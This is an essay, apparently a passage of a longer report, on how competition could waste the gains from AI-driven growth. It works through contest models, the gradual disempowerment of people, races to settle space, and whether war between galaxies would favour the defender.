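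Suppose people need 30 of every 100 units of output to live and work. Rivals can then waste at most 70 percent of output on competition. If machines take over the work and output rises to 1,000, the same people need only 3 percent of it. Production also no longer depends on their 30 units, so a government could cut them without losing any output. Machines would still need electricity and spare parts, so some limit would remain. If this upkeep took a fifth of output, rivals could waste up to 80 percent.

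Removing the old limit matters only if rivals would otherwise have reached it. Two equal rivals at r = 1 never destroy more than half of what they have, so a limit of 70 percent makes no difference to them. Ten such rivals would destroy 90 percent if everything were contestable, so the same limit would reduce their losses.

People's preferences also limit spending, since most would rather have a bigger house than a bigger arsenal. That restraint disappears if the people or systems in charge care mainly about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's payoff as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Such a country never has enough capability, because a rival's gain always cancels some of its own. The paper concludes that both countries would cut alignment effort to the lowest workable level, since alignment slows them down.

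### Spending that rivals can use again

The models treat everything spent on a contest as lost, but a company that builds a data centre to outdo a rival can later use it to design drugs. Such reuse may not reduce the total loss, because rivals who expect to recover some of their money find competing cheaper and so compete harder.

When two rivals contest the fixed prize of 100 at r = 1, each spends 25 if nothing is recoverable. If they can recover half of what they spend, each spends 50, because a unit of effort then uses up only half a unit. Each gets 25 back and so still loses 25. The production model gives the same result as long as the rivals have enough resources to expand their spending. Two rivals with c = 0.8 who can recover half of their spending put 80 percent of their resources into the contest and lose 40 percent, the same share they lose when nothing is recoverable.

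Reusing what rivals spend on competing reduces the loss if the benefit goes to someone else or the rivals didn't expect it, because then it doesn't encourage them to spend more. Suppose two rivals use up 4 units out of 10, and half of that goes into computing capacity. If the public later gets 60 percent of the value of that capacity, it recovers 1.2 units, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.8.

Inventions are the classic benefit of this kind. *The Economics of War* (2026) models a country whose military spending takes money away from investment but also produces innovations that the rest of the economy can use. In the model, growth is fastest at some military burden above zero, and spending beyond that point slows it. The author chose typical parameter values, so the model shows that such a peak is possible but does not measure where it lies.

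### Growth against burning

Even a large increase in burning can leave everyone better off if output grows enough. Suppose today's output is 1, there are two rivals, r = 1, and the contestable fraction c is 0.1. Then 5 percent of output is burned, leaving a usable value of 0.95. If AI multiplies output by 10 and raises c to 0.8, the burned share rises to 40 percent. People lose 4 of the 10 units produced, but the remaining 6 are more than six times what they had before.

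Usable value would fall below today's 0.95 only if rivals wasted more than 90 percent of the larger output on competing. Two equal rivals at r = 1 cannot waste that much, even if all of the output is contestable.

The table gives three illustrative cases with invented parameters, because nobody can measure c or r for an economy that does not exist yet.

| Case | c | r | Rivals | Burned | Usable value if output is 10 | Usable value if output stays at 1 |
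|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: property as secure as today | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5% | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Middle: most output open to capture | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 6 | 0.6 |
| High: everything open to capture, many rivals, decisive contests | 1 | 2 | 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Only the high case leaves people poorer than today despite the growth, and that result is sensitive to the assumptions. If r were 1 in that case, ten rivals would waste 90 percent of output and keep 1 unit, about what they have now. If a tenth of output were also secure, they would keep 1.9 units, about twice as much as today. So competition would have to be nearly unrestrained to cancel a tenfold gain. The loss in the middle case is easier to overlook, since people about six times richer than today might never notice that two fifths of their output was wasted.

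The table leaves out accidents. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may persist, and that the value of AI will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. Such damage reduces the same total as burning does, though it is a separate kind of loss.

The table also shows totals rather than amounts per person. If the population grew tenfold along with output, each person in the middle case would have 0.6, which is less than today. Something like this may have happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Assadi recounts that farmers got more food from each piece of land, so their societies grew larger and won fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. AI systems that can copy themselves could multiply much faster than farmers did, but this matters here only if the copies have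 a claim on the economy's output.

### When growth stops

Growth in output can hide a rise in the burned fraction, but only while the growth continues. Suppose the burned fraction starts at 5 percent. If output grows by 30 percent in a year, the fraction can rise to 26 percent and people will still have more to use than the year before. If output grows by 3 percent, the fraction can rise to only about 7 percent. With no growth, any rise makes people poorer.

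Assadi argues that growth in income per person must eventually stop if people can get only so much wealth from a fixed quantity of resources. Population growth might then push incomes back down to subsistence, making the modern era a brief exception.

The loss also depends on whether rivals are wasting a yearly flow or a stock that nobody can replace. Rivals who waste 5 percent of this year's harvest can still have a full harvest next year. If they destroy 5 percent of what remains of a mineral deposit each year, less than half is left after 14 years.

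In the model by Delgado-Vega and Lee, competition eventually stops growth. With two equal sides, growth stops when the pie reaches about 31 units if a contribution adds one unit and a successful grab moves 1/64 of the pie. AI could change both numbers. If it made contributions ten times as productive, the pie would grow to 310 units. But if it also made grabs eight times as large, growth would stop at 30 units, and the extra productivity would not make the pie larger in the long run. A natural limit on the size of the pie does not prevent this loss, because both sides can foresee that they will fight when they reach it.

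Delgado-Vega and Lee describe three ways out. One is growth that speeds up as the pie gets bigger. If each contribution enlarges the pie by a fixed percentage, contributing can stay more attractive than grabbing however large the pie gets. With grabs of 1/64, an equal owner whose rival is contributing does better by contributing too if that adds more than about 3 percent to the pie. With grabs of 1/8, contributing has to add more than 33 percent. AI might bring such growth for a while, but it could not last on fixed resources, and Delgado-Vega and Lee cite research that questions whether growth works this way even now.

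Another safeguard is rules, such as regulation or checks and balances, that make grabbing harder as the pie grows. The rules have to tighten quickly. If the pie quadruples and the fraction moved by a successful grab only halves, the grab still brings in twice as many units as before, and growth eventually stops.

Patient sides may be able to keep cooperating if conflict destroys enough of the pie, though this is a less comforting solution. Each can then threaten the other with something worse than a stalemate. In the basic model, a fight only freezes the pie at its current size, which is too mild a punishment to deter anyone.

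A more hopeful view is that rich rivals will not care enough to fight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity makes a neighbour a more tempting target but also makes an attacker value the loot less.

Suppose a ruler values each doubling of wealth equally and can start a war with a 90 percent chance of increasing their wealth by half and a 10 percent chance of reducing it to bare subsistence. The war is worth it only if the ruler's wealth is less than about 38 times the subsistence level, so growth could make an aggressive ruler more cautious.

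This argument works only for dangerous contests. When rivals spend a known amount to win a known share, as in the production model, a ruler who wants only slightly more still gains by arming exactly as much as a greedy one. Assadi adds that satiation is a feature of present human psychology that AI systems or future people might lack.

### Who uses what remains

Competition can leave people with less by destroying value, and people could also lose control of what is left. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this loss of control could happen without a sudden takeover. Companies and governments now serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, competition pushes companies and governments to spend less on human welfare, because those that keep spending on it fall behind.

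Two hypothetical countries each start with an output of 1, all of it produced by AI. The first gives 30 percent of its output to its citizens and invests the rest, while the second gives its citizens 5 percent. If investment earns 20 percent a year, the first economy grows by 14 percent a year and the second by 19 percent. After 20 years, the first country's citizens receive 4.1 units a year, compared with 1.6 in the second, but the second country's economy is 2.4 times as large. If the first country is afraid of what its rival could do with that advantage, it has to give its citizens a smaller share and invest more.

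Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's influence shrinks while they may still be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need. The growth arithmetic gives a rough idea of where the first becomes the second. People now consume about 0.7 units of an output of 1. In the middle case, where 6 units remain after the contest, people would be worse off than today if they received less than about 12 percent of them. A smaller share could therefore leave people worse off even if the contest did not burn 90 percent of output.

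The argument depends on AI continuing to improve until people are no longer needed. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), which criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed many human workers, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

Assadi calls a future an *evolutionary future* if competition shapes it and almost nobody would have chosen it. Such a future could in principle be good. He names three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong cooperation between many countries, or a strong defensive advantage. Someone who gives the first an even chance, and each of the others an even chance if those before it fail, must accept a 12.5 percent chance that none of the three will exist. Assadi argues that they must then give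 an evolutionary future at least that probability, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover.

A strong defensive advantage would deal with both problems in the two-country example. The generous country could let its rival grow 2.4 times as large and carry on as before, because a larger economy would not help the rival take anything. In the contest model, that means c is close to zero, so neither side has much reason to arm. Assadi's historical example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere, but for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach the islands.

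## The race to settle space

A strong defensive advantage protects what people already hold, but most of the resources anyone could ever use belong to nobody yet. They lie around the roughly 10²² other stars within reach, and the first group to arrive at a star may be able to keep it. If rivals burned a large part of those resources in a race to claim the rest, the loss would be far greater than any that competition on Earth could cause.

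### Colonists at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, models colonists who spread by sending out *seeds*. A seed is a probe that lands at an *oasis*, such as a star, builds up an economy there and then launches seeds of its own. Hanson first assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis that nobody has reached, especially against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so an oasis goes to whoever lands first.

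Competition then favours the fastest colonists. Suppose the resources of an oasis are enough to build 1,000 seeds, and one seed in 500 survives the journey. Each colony founds two more on average, so colonists can take more risks. Some launch earlier or aim farther, so that only one seed in 900 survives. Their numbers still grow, and they reach the next oases first. Colonists who keep some resources back in order to live well fall behind, and this continues until there is no slack left. At a stable frontier, on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony, so in this example 999 out of 1,000 are lost.

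Frontier colonists will also spend far more resources on sturdier seeds. Suppose a journey has a constant risk per light year and one plain seed in a trillion survives it. A seed that halves the risk has a one in a million chance of surviving, which is the square root of the plain seed's chance. Each sturdier seed is therefore worth building even if it takes almost as many resources as a million plain ones.

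The colonists in Hanson's 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, don't use everything. They launch their seeds when growth at an oasis slows down, and those who fall behind hurry on instead of starting slow projects to extract what is left. Hanson points out that a region they had passed through could look much like the space around us, quiet and full of unused resources. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks largely untouched.

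According to the chapter, competition at the frontier only weakly disfavors colonists who leave a few people behind. Those few could repopulate the whole region and then hold it, because conquering a settled oasis would take more resources than it would gain. Life at the frontier could therefore be brutal while the space behind it filled with people living well on the resources the colonists had left. Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

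### Slower by a trillionth

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued that people who want to use the stars for good would be almost exactly as competitive as colonists who care only about expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations of these kinds, which he called Eudaimonians and Locusts. The Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, can travel as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating those lives.

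Their probes have to carry instructions to do this. But any probe that can settle a star needs an enormous store of technical knowledge, and the extra instructions might add a billionth to it. Since the rest of the probe weighs much more than its memory, Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow it down by only a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, which puts them about four days behind, a smaller difference than luck with meteorites would make.

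A tiny speed handicap could still decide the outcome if the race went on forever. A civilization that started 10 light years behind another and travelled a trillionth faster would need to cover about 10 trillion light years to catch up. But the universe is expanding, so probes can never reach galaxies more than some billions of light years away. Selection also needs variation between generations, and Shulman expected error-correcting codes to make mutations in digital instructions many orders of magnitude rarer than those in living things.

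Shulman's last point was that burning a star to speed up the frontier makes sense only while much of the reachable universe is still unsettled. As less remains, each speed-up gains less, and the Eudaimonians have no reason to burn the last oases they settle. This could save a great deal, because about half of a sphere's volume lies in the outer fifth of its radius.

Hanson agreed in the comments that patient colonists could control a large fraction of the surviving resources if they held a large fraction of the frontier at the start, competed as aggressively as everyone else, and used an oasis only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. A commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

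Their agreement is mostly about shares. The Eudaimonians keep up by burning as many resources as the Locusts do in the early stages, so they could end up with half of the reachable universe and still lose much of what they might have had. The size of the loss depends on how many resources it takes to go faster and how much extra speed is worth using them for.

### What speed costs

In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) calculates the tradeoff between the speed and number of probes for a civilization that can turn mass into energy perfectly. If it makes probes out of a fraction f of its mass and uses the rest to launch them, they travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. With half of the mass in probes, they reach 87 percent of light speed, while with a tenth, they reach 99.5 percent but there are a fifth as many.

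The table shows what a kilogram of probe needs at different speeds, and how far behind a beam of light it arrives after travelling a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch energy, as a multiple of the energy in the probe's own mass | Years behind light |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 111 million |
| 99% | 6.1 | 10 million |
| 99.9% | 21 | 1 million |
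| 99.99% | 70 | 100,000 |

Each extra nine in a probe's speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, takes more than three times as much energy as the one before and saves only about a tenth as much time. But if the first probe to land gets the whole star, arriving a day before a rival is enough, so rivals will keep using more energy for smaller and smaller leads until something prevents them from going faster.

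Dust could do that, because at 87 percent of light speed a grain weighing 2.5 millionths of a gram hits with the energy of about 50 kilograms of TNT. By Sandberg's rule, a probe survives only if the impact energy is lower than the energy that holds its material together. This limits a probe as strong as diamond to about 13 percent of light speed if it weighs 30 grams, 63 percent if it weighs 1 kilogram and 97 percent if it weighs 10 kilograms. Heavier probes also face other limits, such as heating. Particles striking a one-metre cube would heat it to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed, though a thin, needle-shaped probe could go faster.

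A probe must also stop when it arrives. At 87 percent of light speed, a perfect rocket needs 3.7 kilograms in total for every kilogram it brings to rest. A fusion rocket needs about 64,000. Stopping takes less fuel on very long journeys, because the expansion of the universe slows the probe.

Even so, Sandberg concludes that speed would use only a very small part of what the probes can reach. The mass-energy of one solar system could launch at least ten 500-tonne probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96 percent of light speed. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge agrees that the energy needed is relatively small, but warns that a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could dramatically alter the conclusions.

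Sandberg names two situations in which spending much more would be rational. In one, the journey is so dangerous that nearly every probe fails. In the other, two rivals have both reached the speed limit, and each sends more probes to improve its chances, like someone buying more lottery tickets.

### The richer group takes everything

When probes travel below the speed limit, a race between unequal groups need not preserve their shares. If two groups start from the same place at the same time, one with 55 units of resources and the other with 45, the richer group can send a probe of the same mass to every star the poorer one aims for and use its extra resources to make each probe slightly faster. It then arrives first everywhere, and its share rises from 55 percent to 100. Sandberg finds this result when each side can see what the other is doing. In the contest model, this is a case where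 decisiveness is so high that any lead wins.

The poorer group can try sending fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but it has to do so secretly, because the richer group can do the same if it finds out. The poorer group could also gather more resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group heads straight for a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to get there directly, but only 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. This works only because the richer group made the mistake of not claiming the nearby stars first.

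Once both groups' probes travel at the speed limit, the richer group loses this advantage, because extra resources no longer make its probes faster. It can still send more of them, so it is more likely to win each star, but no longer certain to. So whether the poorer group gets anything depends partly on how many resources both groups need to reach the limit.

An agreement would end the waste in this race but would not protect the poorer group. If that group expects to win nothing in an open race, it should accept almost any offer, and the richer group has little reason to make a generous one. The poorer group does much worse here than under the paradox of power, in which the poorer side of a conflict tends to gain share.

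Launching late is less risky for distant targets, because a small speed advantage can make up for the delay. A group that waits 1,000 years can still arrive first at a galaxy a billion light years away if its probes travel about a millionth faster. Across the 100,000 light years of our own galaxy, its probes would have to be about 1 percent faster. Groups that want time to decide how to use the stars could therefore wait if they used the delay to improve their technology, but they might lose the nearby stars to groups that launched sooner.

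### Two galaxies and many ships

Ryan Greenblatt guessed that burning more resources would win hardly any more territory. Wei Dai disputed this in the thread *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. He first posted a passage by a language model, which he said matched his own understanding. According to the passage, the energy needed rises without limit as a probe approaches light speed, so colonizers would have to turn almost everything they had into propulsion.

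That passage shows that extra speed takes a lot of resources, but not that the benefit justifies using them. Another participant objected that beyond some number of nines in the fraction of light speed, going faster gives no meaningful advantage. Most of the mass also lies between the starting point and the far edge of the universe, and by the time colonists have slowed down and begun to harvest it, the frontier is already far away. Dai conceded that his argument had not been conclusive, but replied that colonists could still gain by sending more ships, including warships and escorts.

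In his two-galaxy model, each player owns half of Galaxy 1 and can spend some of it to win part of Galaxy 2. A player that spends *a* while its rival spends *b* ends up with (0.5 − *a*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*). As in the fixed-prize contest at *r* = 1, each player spends a quarter of the prize. Each keeps 0.25 of Galaxy 1 and wins 0.5 of Galaxy 2, for a total of 0.75, instead of the 1 it would have if they had split Galaxy 2 evenly without spending anything.

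The loss is a quarter of the two galaxies, but the model can give almost any answer once there are more galaxies to win. Suppose the players compete for 1,000 galaxies in a single round of launches. They would like to use far more resources than they have, so they burn all of Galaxy 1, which is only about 0.1 percent of the 1,001 galaxies. If they instead compete for 100 galaxies one after another, and can use what they have already won to compete for the next, they burn half a galaxy each time, or 50 out of 101. Ten rivals would burn about 90 of the 101.

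The number of stages in the race matters as much as the number of ships. If colonists can reach nearly everything directly from home, they can burn little besides what they have at home. If they have to stop along the way, they can also burn the resources they gain at each stop to compete in the next stage. Dai suspected that direct launches might be uncompetitive beyond about ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies, which would leave intermediate colonies with many tempting targets. Sandberg reports calculations in which a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86 percent farther if it stops every billion years to refuel and speed up again, because cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe. The benefit is smaller for very fast probes.

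A participant in the exchange named Toby, presumably the philosopher Toby Ord, had studied the question the year before. He had previously thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but now put the chance at about 30 percent. He pointed out that Hanson never estimates the fraction lost in his papers, so they are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth.

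How quickly colonists can use up a star is therefore crucial. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. If colonists could use only its light, and the race passed through within a million years, they would use about a ten-thousandth of that light and an even smaller part of the energy in the star's mass. Dai suggested getting around this limit by feeding matter into small black holes and using the radiation they give off, which would turn mass directly into energy. Whether anyone could do this fast enough is an open question.

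Ord also doubted that locust-like colonists would evolve within a galaxy, because probes could probably reach all of its stars in one or two hops, leaving few generations for selection. He thought the problem was somewhat more serious between galaxies. He accepted that competing to send more ships might still be very wasteful, and said there were no strong arguments either way.

Haste could also reduce value in a way the two-galaxy model leaves out. A colder universe allows more computation from the same energy, so a civilization might do best to save most of its resources for the far future. Sandberg cites an argument that using them too early can reduce the computation they allow by a factor of 10³⁰. If rivals use their resources early for fear of losing them, a modest amount of burning could account for only a small part of the total loss.

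Rivals may have limited time to agree on restraint. Hanson argues that while the economy near Earth is still growing fast, richer and more advanced expeditions could overrun anyone who broke away early. Once growth slows and varied groups of colonists are moving away fast enough, he argues, threats and rewards from the centre no longer reach them. Sandberg does not expect large-scale settlement to waste significant resources, but warns that bad ground rules could cause major waste if they were in place when distant colonies lost contact. So even if Greenblatt is right that negotiation would be easy, it may have to happen before the race begins.

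### War between galaxies

Rivals could also waste resources by fighting over settled galaxies. Millidge argued in 2025 that such wars would strongly favour the defender. He imagined a war between our galaxy and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, in which each side controls the energy of a whole galaxy and neither can break the known laws of physics.

The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser powered by many stars. A 10³⁵-watt beam focused on one spot could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But the attacker sees targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The laser can hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not small habitats that change course at random.

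Projectiles moving at nearly the speed of light can correct their aim on the way. But because they are slower than light, a defender that spots the launch of one moving at 90 percent of light speed has roughly 250,000 years to prepare. The defender only needs to push it slightly off course with a laser, rather than destroy it. Invasion ships have to brake, which gives off heat or exhaust that the defender can see for thousands of years. Any ships that get through face a defender with all of its industry close at hand.

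An anonymous review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections to Millidge's physics but concludes that defence probably still wins. One objection is that light spreads out as it travels, so the laser would need a much wider aperture than Millidge assumed. The review puts the width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which looks too high, since its own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre. The spreading also would not make a fixed target safe. Apertures of 1,000 kilometres would spread the beam over tens of millions of kilometres, but 10³⁵ watts would still deliver enough energy to destroy the Earth in about six hours.

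Another objection is that deflecting a projectile takes substantial energy. The review estimates that deflecting one of a million tonnes takes about 10²⁰ joules. Launching the same projectile at 90 percent of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still use around a million times as much energy as the defender.

The most serious objection may be that Millidge assumes two evenly matched sides. One commenter asked whether a civilization a billion years ahead could overwhelm a defender with numbers, and another pointed out that people once expected aircraft to behave like boats in the sky. Millidge thinks the defender's advantage is much smaller within a single galaxy, where signals take years or centuries rather than millions of years. A race that divided one galaxy between rivals would therefore be more likely to end in war than one that gave each rival whole galaxies.

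Defence also destroys value, even for a side that never loses. In Millidge's account, defenders survive a surprise attack by scattering their people and machines among billions of moving habitats. They give up efficient power stations around stars and dense computing centres, which could support faster and more powerful minds because signals travel shorter distances. A civilization might do this only because it feared an attack, and it would then lose value while its share stayed the same.

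A defensive advantage also does not stop the race for unclaimed stars. It may even intensify it, since whoever arrives first can expect to keep the stars they claim. Hanson's later chapter assumes that settled oases are easy to defend, and its colonists still race.

This matters for an estimate by a commenter on Joe Carlsmith's talk. The commenter put the expected loss from unchecked locust-like agents at 20 percent, based on an 80 percent chance that defence dominates in space. The commenter was probably Greenblatt, because the same comment lists vacuum decay as a way strategy-stealing could fail, as he does in his exchange with Dai. If these agents took only half of everything when attack has the advantage, the expected loss would be 10 percent.

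Burning resources in the race would raise the expected loss. No treaty can restrain Locusts, so anyone who wanted to keep pace with them would have to burn as much as they do, even if defence were strong. Suppose the race has a 30 percent chance of wasting most of the resources, which was Ord's guess for an uncoordinated race in our galaxy, and take "most" to mean three quarters. If defence dominates with 80 percent probability, this raises the expected loss by 18 points, from 20 to 38 percent. Both probabilities are personal guesses, and the comment calls for serious precautions as long as nobody knows whether defence will dominate.
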